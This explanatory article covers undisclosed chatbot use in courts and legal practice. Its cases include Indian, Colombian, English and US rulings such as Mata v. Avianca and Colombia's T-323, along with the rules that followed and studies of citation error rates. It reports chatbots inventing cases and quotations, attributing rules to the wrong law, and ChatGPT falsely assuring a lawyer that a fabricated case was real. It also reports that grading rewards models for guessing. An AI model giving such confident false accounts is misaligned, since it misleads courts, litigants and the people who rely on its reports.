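# Undisclosed chatbot use by judges, officials and lawyers, and its effect on oversight

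## Background: chatbots, written reasons and the checks on a decision

In August 2025 a junior civil judge in Vijayawada, in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, refused a request by the defendants in a land dispute to strike out a court-appointed commissioner's survey report. She cited four earlier judgments, one of which had the year 1071 in its reference. The defendants' lawyer could find none of them, by reference or by the parties' names. When the state's High Court asked the judge to explain, she said she had used an artificial intelligence tool for the first time, had believed the references it displayed were genuine, and could not now find them in any law journal or official database. The exchange appears in the High Court's ruling *Unknown vs Solicitors Regulation Authority* (2026), whose database title is unrelated to its parties.

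Judges, court staff, lawyers and public officials in many countries now use chatbots in their work. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Perplexity, is a program built on a large language model that writes text in reply to a typed request. Undisclosed use means using one in official or legal work without telling the people it affects, and often without telling a superior. The reason is often simply a heavy workload. *Inside India's courts, AI's growing role sparks concern* (Pandit and Zaffar, 2026) puts the backlog in Indian courts at roughly 55 million cases. Failing to disclose chatbot use does not always break a rule. Judges in England and Wales, for example, generally need not describe the research behind a judgment, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025).

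### Who does not know

Undisclosed use comes in four kinds, according to who is unaware of it, and a single act can belong to several.

When judges or officials don't tell the public that they used a chatbot, the ruling or letter still goes out under their name, and readers cannot tell which sentences the chatbot drafted. The Vijayawada order looked like any other until the defendants checked its references.

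Hiding chatbot use from the other party matters most in litigation, where each side has to answer what the other files. In a 2025 Singapore High Court case, the claimants' lawyer cited a precedent that a generative AI tool had made up. The defendant's lawyer discovered that the precedent did not exist and asked the court for the cost of finding this out. The court ordered the claimants' lawyer to pay costs personally.

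A clerk or junior lawyer may draft with a chatbot and hand the text up as their own work, without their boss knowing. Some courts have written rules to address this. In New South Wales, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*, the Chief Justice has directed judges to require their associates and researchers to disclose any use of generative AI. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary asks English judges to discuss AI use with their staff.

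People may also use AI without recognising it, because it is built into ordinary software such as search engines, translation programs, grammar checkers and legal research services. In an English case of 2025, which the Andhra Pradesh High Court quotes at length, the Solicitors Regulation Authority listed about 27 cases that a litigant had cited against it and that it could not find. The judge thought that two of them were real cases, cited with small mistakes. The litigant denied using AI. He said that he had searched Google for "case law in support of mental health problems", and he accepted that many of the cases did not exist. If his account was true, one possible source of the false cases is an AI-written summary in the search results, and a person in that position could honestly say that he had never used a chatbot.

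### How a chatbot comes to invent a case

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text, split into words and pieces of words. Training repeatedly adjusts the model until it gives high probability to the piece that comes next in the text. When a user types a request, the model computes a probability for every possible next piece. The program picks one of the more likely pieces, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. None of these steps involves looking up information. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary warns judges that public chatbots do not answer from authoritative databases and that the most likely combination of words is not necessarily the most accurate answer.

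This procedure works badly for legal citations, which follow a rigid form. One of the Vijayawada references, "(2013) 14 SCC 95", gives a year, a volume, the abbreviation of a series of law reports and a page. A model trained on thousands of such strings easily reproduces the form, but no pattern determines which judgment begins on page 95, and that fact may appear in the training text once or never.

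In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) calculate a minimum for how often a model generates errors. ("Hallucination" is the usual word for a plausible falsehood from a chatbot.) They imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are random errors, and they use the model's own probabilities to sort them. The share of errors in the model's generated text is then at least about twice the share of statements it missorts. Two corrections reduce this figure, but both are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. When facts have no pattern and are missing from the training text, the model missorts close to half the statements, so nearly every answer will be wrong. A simpler version of the result concerns birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once,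 the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. This holds even when the training text contains no errors, and whether or not the model writes one word at a time. The popular explanation that a chatbot "only predicts the next word" therefore leaves out the main point, which is that some facts cannot be inferred from any amount of other text.

Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after this training because of how developers grade their answers. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a blank or an "I don't know", so guessing improves a model's expected score, as it would a student's. The researchers asked a leading open model three times for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known, and got three different wrong dates.

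When a chatbot guesses a reference, it tends to combine parts of real ones with invented details. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for papers on a marketing technique. The model returned a nonexistent article, complete with four authors, a journal, a volume and page numbers. The journal was real, and some of the surnames apparently came from one genuine study and the start of the title from another, but the model had made up the rest of the title and the numbers. In a test on 100 computer science references, it reproduced the references almost word for word for papers with about 1,200 citations or more, and did much worse on obscure ones. It learned titles and first authors earliest, and publication years hardly at all. The sample is small and academic. If the same pattern holds for case law, a chatbot will cite landmark judgments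 correctly but invent minor ones to fit the point at hand, and minor judgments are where a busy lawyer most needs help.

Chatbots fabricate citations when they are asked for sources. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that ten commercial models produced no formal citations in 3,030 answers to questions that did not call for any. Every fabricated reference followed a request to cite, and legal drafting almost always involves such a request. Giving the model access to a database only partly helps, because, as *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) points out, the model can still corrupt the details while processing the search results. Newer models invent cases less often than those of 2023 did, but they still invent some.

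### Invented and misattributed citations

An invented citation, also called a hallucinated citation, is a reference to a case, law, quotation or other source that does not exist. Suppose a tenant's lawyer asks a chatbot for a case supporting the rule that a landlord who accepts late rent for a year cannot then evict the tenant for lateness. The chatbot cites *Marlow v. Dentwick Estates* (2011), with a court, volume and page, but no court ever decided that case. (Both the rule and the case are made up for this example.)

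Now suppose that *Oakes v. Tarrant Housing* (1998) is a real judgment about who must repair a leaking roof, and the chatbot makes a misattributed citation by citing it for the late-rent rule. Anyone with a legal database can find out in a few minutes that *Marlow* doesn't exist, but somebody has to read *Oakes* to find the error, because the case is real.

Actual citation errors are often messier. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, describe citations that combine the name of one case with the volume and page of another. They also found invented quotations attributed to real judgments, and page references that lead to the wrong passage.

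People made such mistakes before chatbots existed. Liu and colleagues mention a made-up citation in a US case from 2009, and their checking software found errors in briefs that predate language models. But fabrication was rare, so an invented case in a recent document is strong evidence that someone used a chatbot. A misattributed case is weak evidence, because lawyers have always sometimes overstated or misread precedents.

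### Precedent, reasons and the people who draft them

An invented case does more damage in court than a bad footnote does elsewhere, because courts rely on precedent. In common-law countries such as England, the United States, India and Singapore, a court must generally follow what higher courts have decided in similar cases. Lawyers argue by citing those decisions, so a lawyer who makes one up has in effect made up law. In countries such as Colombia and Argentina, courts rely more on codes and statutes, though they cite earlier rulings too.

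Judges, and in many settings officials, have to give written reasons for their decisions. These set out the facts they accepted, the law that applied, and how they applied it to those facts. The losing side needs the reasons to judge whether an appeal is worth the money, and later courts read them to find the legal rule behind the decision.

The person who signs the reasons often did not write the first draft. A judge's office, known as chambers, includes law clerks and sometimes interns. At the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, clerks research the law, review the filings and propose opinions and orders. A district judge generally has three clerks, all law graduates, and some stay only a year or two. A clerk's ordinary work includes checking the citations in draft opinions. In US trial courts, one party's lawyer may also write a draft ruling, called a proposed order,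 for the judge to sign or adapt. This saves the court time, but the judge has to read the draft as the work of an interested party.

So getting help with drafting is a long-standing and lawful practice, but handing over the decision is unlawful. Felsky and Eltis (2024) devote the preamble of *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts* to this rule. The version that the Victorian Law Reform Commission quotes bars judges from delegating decision-making authority, "whether to a law clerk, administrative assistant, or computer program". Québec's courts took the same position in joint guidelines, described in CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026). Ministers and other officials have a comparable duty when a statute gives a power to them in particular, unless the law lets them pass it on.

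Courts disagree about how far drafting a judgment is separate from deciding the case. New South Wales forbids judges to use generative AI to formulate reasons, analyse evidence or even proofread a judgment. The English guidance treats it as a potentially useful secondary tool, provided that judges read the underlying documents themselves. The disagreement reflects an older question about whether judges make up their minds partly by writing their reasons. If they do, a judge who lets a program write the reasons has handed over part of the decision. The concern is much smaller if the reasons only record a conclusion the judge has already reached.

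A party that loses can usually appeal to a higher court, which mostly works from the written record rather than hearing the witnesses again. The higher court may uphold the order, change it, or vacate it, which cancels its legal effect. The Vijayawada case depended on what an appeal court is supposed to review. The Andhra Pradesh High Court let the order stand, reasoning that if the trial judge had applied the right law correctly, the mere mention of non-existent rulings was no ground for setting her order aside. This approach spares the parties a second round of proceedings when the answer was right anyway, but it leaves on file reasons that could not have justified that answer.

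In February 2026 the Supreme Court of India took a much harder line in *Gummadi Usha Rani & Anr. versus Sure Mallikarjuna Rao & Anr* (2026). The judges were concerned more with the process than the outcome, and declared that basing a decision on fake judgments would be misconduct, not an error in decision-making. They called for a fuller examination of the issue and barred the trial court from relying on the survey report in the meantime. In July the court set aside a tribunal's insolvency ruling because the ruling relied on invented precedents, according to Telangana Today's *SC orders zero tolerance for AI-hallucinated legal precedents* (2026).

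### Five checks on a decision

Appeal is one of five checks that a decision normally faces, each at a different moment and in different hands.

1. The author verifies the draft, by looking up every source and reading the passage. This is the cheapest point at which to catch a mistake, and the author knows better than anyone where each sentence came from. When a machine produced the draft, the usual term is human oversight: a person able to understand, check and reject the output does so before it takes effect. That person has to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. As Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026), in *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?*, notes, the European Union's AI Act mentions this bias by name in its oversight rules for high-risk systems.

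2. A superior reviews it. The judge reads the clerk's draft, the senior partner reads the junior's. A second reader may catch what the first missed, but the review also settles responsibility, because the signature makes the text the signer's own. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary holds judges personally responsible for whatever goes out in their name.

3. The opponent challenges it. Court procedure puts the papers in front of the person with the strongest motive to find a fault in them, and gives that person a chance to reply. This is how the false citations came to light in both Singapore and Vijayawada. When an agency refuses a permit or cancels a grant there may be no opposing lawyer, and the challenge falls to whoever received the letter.

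4. A higher court hears an appeal. It corrects the error in the individual case and keeps the law consistent from one court to the next. Somebody has to bring the appeal, and the court needs written reasons to work on.

5. An outsider looks back later. An auditor, a journalist or a citizen with a legal right to official records asks how the decision came about. In a US lawsuit, discovery can do a similar job: each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Looking back can reveal patterns that no single case shows, and it holds an office to account after the event. It requires an audit trail, the stored record from which an outsider can reconstruct how officials reached a decision, who took part and what tools they used. UNESCO's guidelines for courts emphasise auditability for this reason, as Digital Watch reported in *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals*.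 A conversation with a chatbot can form part of the trail if someone keeps it. To protect confidential information, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary advises judges to switch off the chat history where they can, a setting under which the conversations disappear permanently after 30 days.

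## Judges who said they used ChatGPT: the Colombian ruling of 2023 and the rules it led to

On 30 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Juan Manuel Padilla García, a labour judge in the Colombian city of Cartagena, included his conversation with the chatbot in a judgment. The ruling soon made headlines abroad. It also gave Colombia's constitutional court a written record of a judge's questions to a chatbot and its replies, which courts rarely have. The Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024) reviewed the case eighteen months later.

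### A boy's therapy and four questions

The claim came from a single mother without steady work, whose young autistic son needed regular therapy. The court calls them Blanca and Emilio to protect their privacy. In August 2022 Blanca asked her health insurer to waive the fees it charged for Emilio's care and to pay for transport, since he often refused to walk. When the insurer did neither, she brought a *tutela*, a fast procedure in which any Colombian judge can order the protection of a fundamental right. The insurer replied that autism is not in itself a mental disability and that no doctor had ordered the transport. A municipal judge ruled for the family in December 2022, and the insurer appealed to Padilla.

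Most of Padilla's judgment is conventional. He cited a 2016 ruling in which the Corte Constitucional had ordered an insurer to waive another autistic boy's fees and pay for his transport. He noted that Emilio's insurer had not disproved the mother's lack of money, and concluded that the fees were an obstacle to the boy's treatment. Then he said he would use artificial intelligence to "extend the arguments" of the decision. He cited as his authority a 2022 law on technology in court proceedings, which deals with remote hearings and electronic documents and does not mention AI.

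The judge first asked ChatGPT whether an autistic minor is exempt from fees for therapy. The answer was yes, under Law 1753 of 2015. He then asked whether judges should grant *tutelas* in such cases. ChatGPT answered that they probably would if the fees were harming the child's right to health, though each case depended on its facts. His third question was whether the fees were a barrier to care, and the answer was that they could be, especially for poor families. Finally, he asked whether the Corte Constitucional had ruled favourably in similar cases. ChatGPT answered that the court had, but did not name any rulings.

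Padilla wrote that he wanted to save drafting time, after checking the information, and did not intend the program to replace the judge. He later testified under oath to the Corte Constitucional that he had used the free version, ChatGPT 3.5, after he had made up his mind. He compared it to looking up a document in a library catalogue. He had also wanted to show the public where the text came from.

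### What critics could check

Juan David Gutiérrez, then at the Universidad del Rosario in Bogotá, objected on Twitter that the judge had copied the answers into a ruling without proper checking, although ChatGPT often produces false statements. He asked ChatGPT the same questions and posted the results. He did not object to using such tools for writing in general, but he called this use neither responsible nor ethical and said judges urgently needed digital literacy.

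The record supports him on the checking. Law 1753 of 2015 exists, but it is the national development plan for 2014 to 2018, and the Corte Constitucional found that the fee exemption comes from other rules. The chatbot had attributed the exemption to the wrong law, and the judge included the error in his judgment despite saying he had verified the output. The chatbot may have got one digit wrong, since Law 1751 of 2015 is Colombia's statute on the right to health.

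Gutiérrez also suspected that Padilla had altered the answers to suit the ruling, which is much harder to establish. Getting different answers from a second run is weak evidence, because the program picks among likely words and rarely writes the same text twice. The first printed answer contains a non-word, "beneficuento", where the Spanish for "benefit" should be. It looks more like a typing slip than a chatbot's error, so perhaps someone retyped the text, but that would not show that anyone deliberately changed it. This kind of openness is limited because the judgment contains the judge's own copy of the conversation, and only the account's stored history could show whether that copy is complete.

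### The Corte Constitucional reruns the questions

The Corte Constitucional chooses which *tutela* rulings to review, and at first it did not choose this one, a poor family's win over an insurer. Two of its own judges and the national ombudsman's office then pressed for a review because of the chatbot. If the judge had not printed the ChatGPT exchange in the ruling, they would have had no such reason, and the case would probably have stayed closed.

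The court questioned Padilla and asked universities, ministries, civil society groups and OpenAI for their views. On 8 March 2024 it also tested ChatGPT 3.5, with three members of staff using separate devices and accounts. One typed Padilla's questions unchanged, another began each question with "I am a labour judge of the Republic of Colombia", and the third posed as a Colombian law student.

ChatGPT did not repeat its confident "yes" of 2023 when it was given Padilla's first question again. The answer to his exact wording was that exemptions vary from country to country, with no mention of Colombia. A staff member posing as a judge got an answer about Colombian health law, which was that the exemption could depend on the type of disability and the family's finances. On the last question, about precedents, ChatGPT gave the staff member a yes, but Padilla's original wording produced a warning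 that the program had no access to case-law databases.

The court concluded that ChatGPT's answers change over time and with the context the user supplies. The first claim is safe. The second is likely but less well supported, because one answer per version cannot separate the effect of context from chance, and the staff forgot to ask the third question in its original wording. The court also asked ChatGPT whether it could issue a judicial decision, and treated its "no" as proof that the tool knows its limits. This is weak evidence, because a chatbot generates statements about itself the same way it generates everything else.

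### Why the ruling stood

The court had to determine whether a judge or a program had decided Emilio's case, and whether the reasons in the judgment were genuine.

The first concerns a guarantee that Colombian lawyers call the natural judge. A person's case must go to a judge whom the law has designated in advance, and who is independent, impartial and, the court now added, human. The second concerns the duty to give reasons. Reasons can fail because they are missing, contradictory, incomplete or false. If a judge relies on something a chatbot made up without noticing that it is false, the reasons may be false and the ruling may breach due process.

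Padilla's judgment passed on both counts because he turned to ChatGPT only after he had stated his position, set out the constitutional rules, found a matching precedent and applied it. The decision would still have had its reasons without the exchange, so the court found no breach of due process and left the ruling valid.

However, a judge can consult a chatbot first and paste in the conversation last, so the order of paragraphs in a judgment is not necessarily the order in which the judge worked. The court had only Padilla's word for the real sequence, and it is odd to ask whether to grant the *tutela* after deciding to grant it. In his favour, the 2016 precedent his reasoning relies on does not appear in the printed answers, so he did not get it from that conversation.

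The court still called his use of the tool improper. He had respected privacy by typing in nothing about the boy or his medical history. But he had included a wrong law, and he had asked a general-purpose chatbot questions that bore on the outcome, without context. The court also found that printing the questions and answers did not satisfy the duty of transparency, because the answers depend so much on what the user tells the program that this was only a partial account.

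### What a judge may not hand over, and what a judge must disclose

Under T-323, judges must interpret the facts, weigh the evidence, give the reasons and reach the decision themselves. The Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, which administers Colombia's courts, explains in a plain-language guide to the ruling that a decision is invalid if an AI system makes it without a judge's own assessment.

The court allowed judges to ask general-purpose chatbots for descriptive information, such as what autism spectrum disorder is or which sources to consult on autistic children's right to health, as long as they verify the answers. Judges may not ask how to resolve a case, which rules out Padilla's second question.

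The court laid down twelve principles, among them responsibility, privacy, verification and human control. It worked out transparency in the most detail. Judges who use an AI tool must:

1. tell the parties that they used it in the proceedings;
2. show why they are competent to use it, for example through training;
3. explain how the system works, including its abilities and limits;
4. account for the use in a way that is understandable, complete and specific;
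5. disclose the data used and the place the output has in the decision;
6. justify why the tool was necessary and suitable.

The list is meant to let the parties contest what the chatbot contributed, but it is demanding. The court noted that nobody outside OpenAI knows clearly how the company trained ChatGPT, and it told judges to avoid "black box" systems, whose inner workings outsiders cannot follow. Read strictly, that instruction rules out most commercial chatbots. The court also worried that checking every answer could add to a judge's workload instead of reducing it.

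A judge who uses a chatbot without disclosing it faces no consequences unless somebody notices. The Corte Constitucional observed that chatbot use had come to light only when judges declared it, and that there might be more cases the parties knew nothing about. It praised Padilla as innovative and loyal, but because he had disclosed his use, he was the one who had to testify and take the criticism. The court thought a ban would be naive. Instead, it extended its ruling to all judges and ordered the Consejo Superior to issue guidelines within four months. It also urged the Consejo to find ways of identifying cases in which judges had used AI.

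The court improved the outcome for Emilio's family. It kept the fee waiver, extended transport from his therapy sessions to all his medical appointments, and ordered the insurer to tell the clinics about the waiver, because many had not known about it.

### The guidelines of December 2024

The Consejo, or Higher Council of the Judiciary, issued the rules on 16 December 2024. By that date, about 30% of those who answered a staff survey had used AI at work. The rules are set out in *Agreement PCSJA24-12243* (2024), where "agreement" means a regulation that judges and court staff must obey.

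The council sorted the permitted uses by how much care they need. It set the fewest conditions on office tasks such as e-mails, scheduling, translation and minutes. It required detailed review of the output for case-law searches, summaries of judgments, transcripts of hearings and edits to the wording of a decision. It required special transparency for summaries of facts and testimony, simulations of how a particular case might end, calculations, and help with the reasons for a decision.

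Court staff must expressly report any use of generative AI in their work. When the use feeds into a decision on the substance of a case, they have to record:

- the tool, the model and the company that provides it;
- the date of use, and that they read and accepted the terms of service;
- what they used it for and how, with the prompts they typed;
- where the output appears, set off by quotation marks, bold, italics or similar, so that a reader can tell the program's sentences from the judge's.

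All this can go in the case file or the decision itself, whether in the main text, a footnote or an annex.

Padilla's ruling would have broken these rules, under which staff are to avoid the free versions of commercial chatbots and not use AI to solve legal problems. But he also disclosed ChatGPT's answers, which the rules do not require. A judge must only record the prompts and mark any output that appears in the text, so if he paraphrases an answer, the parties may never see the original.

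The council's rules also do not clearly distinguish helping with a decision from making it. They allow judges to use a chatbot for help with the reasons for a decision, but forbid them to apply the law or give reasons "based exclusively" on its answers. A judge who changes a few sentences of a chatbot's answer could argue that the reasons are no longer based exclusively on it.

Enforcement depends mostly on users' candour. The judiciary's technology unit gathers information from users periodically, but staff need not report one-off uses, and the agreement sets no penalty of its own. The Corte Constitucional had pointed out on 2 August 2024 that only declared use was visible. Four and a half months later, the council had written a much better declaration form but had set up no way to identify judges who leave it blank.

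### Later rulings with false quotations

A case from the city of Sincelejo shows how little an outsider can tell when nobody declares whether they used a chatbot. A creditor won a judgment in 2021, and the case was then inactive for more than two years. At 9:37 a.m. on 11 July 2024, she asked the court to seize part of the debtor's pay. At 3:08 p.m. the debtor asked it to close the case as abandoned, which Colombian law allows after two years of inactivity. In August 2025 the regional tribunal sided with the debtor. It held that a request made after the two years had passed came too late, and quoted two Supreme Court rulings to that effect.

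Both rulings exist, but neither contains the words quoted. In *STC17832-2025* (2025), the Corte Suprema de Justicia (Supreme Court) compared the quotations with its own texts. The first resembled a real sentence, but the second, which contained the rule that decided the case, matched nothing. Because the tribunal had based its conclusion on these passages alone, the court cancelled the order and gave the tribunal 48 hours to decide again. In effect, the court checked whether any reasons remained without the unreliable text, the same test that Padilla's ruling had passed.

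The Corte Suprema de Justicia quoted T-323 on the duty to verify sources and added that this duty applies in every context, with or without AI. It did not find that anyone had used a chatbot. Invented words attached to a real case number are a typical chatbot error, but careless notes could also produce them. In the Cartagena case, judges could question the user, repeat the prompts and trace the wrong law to a particular answer. In this case, they could only establish that the quotations were false. It remains unknown how the passages got into the order and whether anyone broke the 2024 guidelines.

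El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial* describes another case, a trial in Cali for sexual offences against a child. Before the closing arguments, the defence found a draft conviction in the digital file, with an assessment of the evidence, an 18-year sentence and signs of AI use. A conviction written at that stage would be alarming even if a person had written it. The Supreme Court ruled for the defendant on due process and impartiality.

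### Ross v. United States: judges answer each other's prompts

American judges have used chatbot exchanges differently, as material for an argument. In *Ross v. United States* (2025), judges on the District of Columbia Court of Appeals disagreed over a trial judge's conviction of Niya Ross for animal cruelty. Ross had left her dog, Cinnamon, in a parked car for more than an hour on a day when the temperature reached 98 degrees Fahrenheit. The car was in the shade with its windows open a few inches, and an animal control officer testified that the dog did not seem distressed. The government argued on appeal that everybody knows a dog would suffer in such conditions. The majority held that common knowledge could not fill the gaps in the evidence and ordered an acquittal.

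Judge Deahl, dissenting, consulted ChatGPT as a possible gauge of common knowledge. He asked whether leaving a dog in 98-degree heat for an hour and 20 minutes would, beyond a reasonable doubt, create a strong likelihood of harm, and ChatGPT answered yes, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's commentary *DC Court of Appeals Weighs In on Use of Large Language Models*. He also pointed out that ChatGPT distinguished a hot car from a cold day outdoors, according to Law360's *District Of Columbia Judges Debate AI In Opinion Nixing Animal Cruelty Conviction* (2025).

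In reply, the majority asked ChatGPT about a car from an earlier case, in which the court had held that a jury could not simply assume that a working ten-year-old Dodge Intrepid was worth at least $1,000. ChatGPT answered that such a car would have cost $3,000 to $5,000 in 2012. If a confident answer from ChatGPT counted as proof, the earlier case would have been decided differently. Both sides said they doubted that ChatGPT was a good proxy for common knowledge.

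The published prompts show that Deahl asked about reasonable doubt, while the majority asked for a price. Greenberg Traurig reports that when the question about the car did concern reasonable doubt, ChatGPT answered more cautiously that the car was probably worth more than $1,000, but that certainty depended on other factors. This weakens the majority's comparison, but it does not show that "beyond a reasonable doubt" means the same thing in a chatbot's answer as it does in court.

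## Lawyers' filings with invented citations

Unlike Padilla, who published his conversation with ChatGPT voluntarily, the New York lawyer Steven Schwartz gave a court the record of his only after the judge had threatened to punish his colleague. Schwartz was working for Roberto Mata, who said that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on an Avianca flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023 the airline asked a federal court to dismiss the claim because Mata had missed the two-year time limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel. Schwartz wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit.

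### Mata v. Avianca

According to *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* by Castel (2023), the judge in the case, Schwartz had practised for about 30 years, always in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of super search engine. He first told it to argue that a bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing, and it answered in general terms without naming a case. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases, and ChatGPT made them up. Schwartz worded all the prompts that Castel quotes as if bankruptcy did pause the time limit.

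Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief under penalty of perjury. LoDuca read it for style and grammar but did not look up any of the cases.

They filed it on 1 March 2023. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cases it cited, and listed seven of the missing ones. Castel could not find them either and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, begins as Susan Varghese's claim over a death and turns into Anish Varghese's claim over an overbooked flight. It also cites other nonexistent cases. Its docket number belonged to an unrelated case, and the clerk of the appeals court said to have decided *Varghese* confirmed that it was not genuine.

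The lawyers' behaviour after Avianca's reply mattered because of the legal test. Rule 11, the federal rule against baseless filings, lets a judge punish a lawyer without a request from the other side. In New York's federal courts, a judge who does so must find that the lawyer acted in bad faith, and sloppy research alone does not meet that standard. (When the opponent asks for the penalty, unreasonable conduct is enough, but the lawyer first gets 21 days to withdraw the document.)

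Castel based much of his finding of bad faith on what the two men did after they were warned. Schwartz had searched for the full *Varghese* decision, could not find it, and did not say so. He told the court that ChatGPT had supplemented his research, then admitted at the hearing that it had been his research. ChatGPT had also told him, when he asked, that *Varghese* was real. He first cited this answer as a reason he had trusted the program, and later said it had confirmed his suspicions. LoDuca obtained extra time by saying he was on vacation, when Schwartz was the one away. Castel also held that signing the brief without any inquiry was bad faith in itself. He wrote that the record would look quite different if the two men had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca's reply.

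He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. They also had to send the ruling to Mata and to every judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion.

### England's Ayinde ruling

In June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with two such cases together. The judgment in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (Sharp, 2025) is useful for deciding what to do when a lawyer denies having used a chatbot, a problem Castel did not face.

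Frederick Ayinde was suing a London council for temporary housing. His trainee barrister, Sarah Forey, cited five cases that did not exist. One carried the official reference number of a real judgment about a charity's business rates. The council's solicitor could not find the cases and wrote twice to the law centre that had hired Forey. In a reply drafted by Forey, the centre called the mistakes "cosmetic errors" and refused to explain them. Mr Justice Ritchie ordered Forey and the centre to pay the council £2,000 each. He could not tell whether Forey had used AI, but he considered it improper to cite fake cases wherever they came from.

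Forey said she had taken the citations from her own list of cases. The court could not inspect the list because she had deleted it on a senior colleague's advice. Sharp thought Forey had either cited fake cases deliberately or used a chatbot, in which case her sworn denial was untrue. Either would be contempt of court, which carries up to two years in prison. In a late statement, Forey touched on another possibility, that she had unknowingly relied on AI-written search summaries, but she offered no evidence for it. The court referred her to her regulator but decided not to start contempt proceedings, partly because the facts would be hard to settle in a short hearing, she was very junior, and others might have failed to supervise her.

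In the other case, a client claiming £89.4 million from a Qatari bank did his own legal research with public AI tools, and his solicitor, Abid Hussain, submitted it to the court without checking it. A judicial assistant went through the 45 citations and found that 18 of the cases did not exist and that many of the others did not contain the quoted words or support the argument. One invented decision was attributed to the judge who was reading the papers. This helped convince Sharp that Hussain had not realised the cases were fake, since a deliberate deception of that kind was bound to fail.

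Sharp held that lawyers must check a chatbot's research against an authoritative source, and that they are responsible for it as they are for a trainee's work. A tax tribunal had suggested that people could reduce the danger by telling the tool not to answer when unsure, but she did not think this made a material difference. She listed what a court can do, from public criticism and costs orders to contempt proceedings and, for deliberate deception, referral to the police. She said public criticism alone would rarely be enough. English regulators had been publishing warnings about chatbots since 2023, and Sharp concluded from the two cases that guidance alone was not enough. She told the heads of law firms and barristers' offices to take practical measures, and said that courts would ask about these in future hearings.

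### Charlotin's count

Damien Charlotin, who teaches AI and law at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such cases. He includes a decision if the court found, or at least implied, that a party had relied on material invented by generative AI. This is usually a false citation, but it can be a false quotation or exhibit. An opponent's accusation is not normally enough, though he uses his own judgment to include some rulings in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed.

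Charlotin's count has risen quickly. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* (2025) reported 129 cases from 12 countries, more than 30 of them added in May 2025. The list had 912 cases in late January 2026, and a copy saved in April showed 1,352. By 10 October it had reached 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill (2026). The list has therefore grown by an average of almost five cases a day since January. *Commit or Abstain* (Demir, 2026) gives the newest figure, 2,203 cases, 1,264 of them from 2026. Of these cases, 933 involve misattributed citations.

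People representing themselves account for a large part of the list, including 28 of the 50 newest entries in the January copy. Another 21 of those entries involve lawyers and one involves a prosecutor. The 50 entries cover only two weeks, but Liu and colleagues found that the share of self-represented people has risen every year. Some of them do not know where the material came from. In a 2023 British tax case, which Sharp summarises, a woman appealing against a penalty relied on nine invented decisions supplied by "a friend in a solicitor's office". When the tribunal asked whether an AI system had generated them, she said it was possible.

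In the same 50 entries, the court rarely learned which program was used. Charlotin names a product in three, marks the tool as "unidentified" in another three, and marks it as "implied" in the remaining 44.

The total is a minimum, because a false citation enters the list only if somebody notices it, a court writes about it, and Charlotin finds the decision. Judges can disregard a doubtful citation without comment, and parties can settle before anyone looks. In one Kansas case on the list, the court never established whether the plaintiff's brief contained invented material. Charlotin ran the brief through a checking program he developed and found at least two invented citations. The list may also include a few cases that did not involve AI, since courts sometimes infer AI use from the false citation alone, but these are probably far fewer than the cases nobody noticed.

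### Error rates of chatbots and legal research tools

Part of the growth must come from wider chatbot use. Liu and colleagues tested whether the chatbots had also improved. They gave 92 requests for legal documents, modelled on filings that had got people into trouble, to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up in two legal databases. They counted a citation as invented if the case did not exist or its name did not match its reference. They did not count misattributed citations, so the true error rates are higher.

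GPT-3.5 models invented about 25% of their citations. The best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, invented 1.23%, but the rate rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. This increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. If errors were spread evenly, a brief with 20 citations would contain about five invented citations with GPT-3.5 and slightly more than one with GPT-5.1.

Newer models also cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 had itself been cited more than 500 times, compared with 105 for one GPT-4o model. Obscure cases can strengthen an argument, but they take longer to check. The study covers one company's models and ends in 2025, so it does not give the error rate of today's chatbots, but it undermines the assumption that each new model will invent fewer cases than the last.

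Specialised research tools also make errors, though many lawyers expect them to solve the problem. These tools search a legal database, then have a language model write an answer from the results. The error rate usually cited for them is 17% to 33% of queries, which UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* traces to a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and others. Some of the companies had marketed their products as free of hallucinations. In an earlier study, general-purpose models made errors on at least 58% of queries. The figures for the research tools describe older products and cover wrong statements of law as well as invented cases, so they do not mean that a third of the citations were fake.

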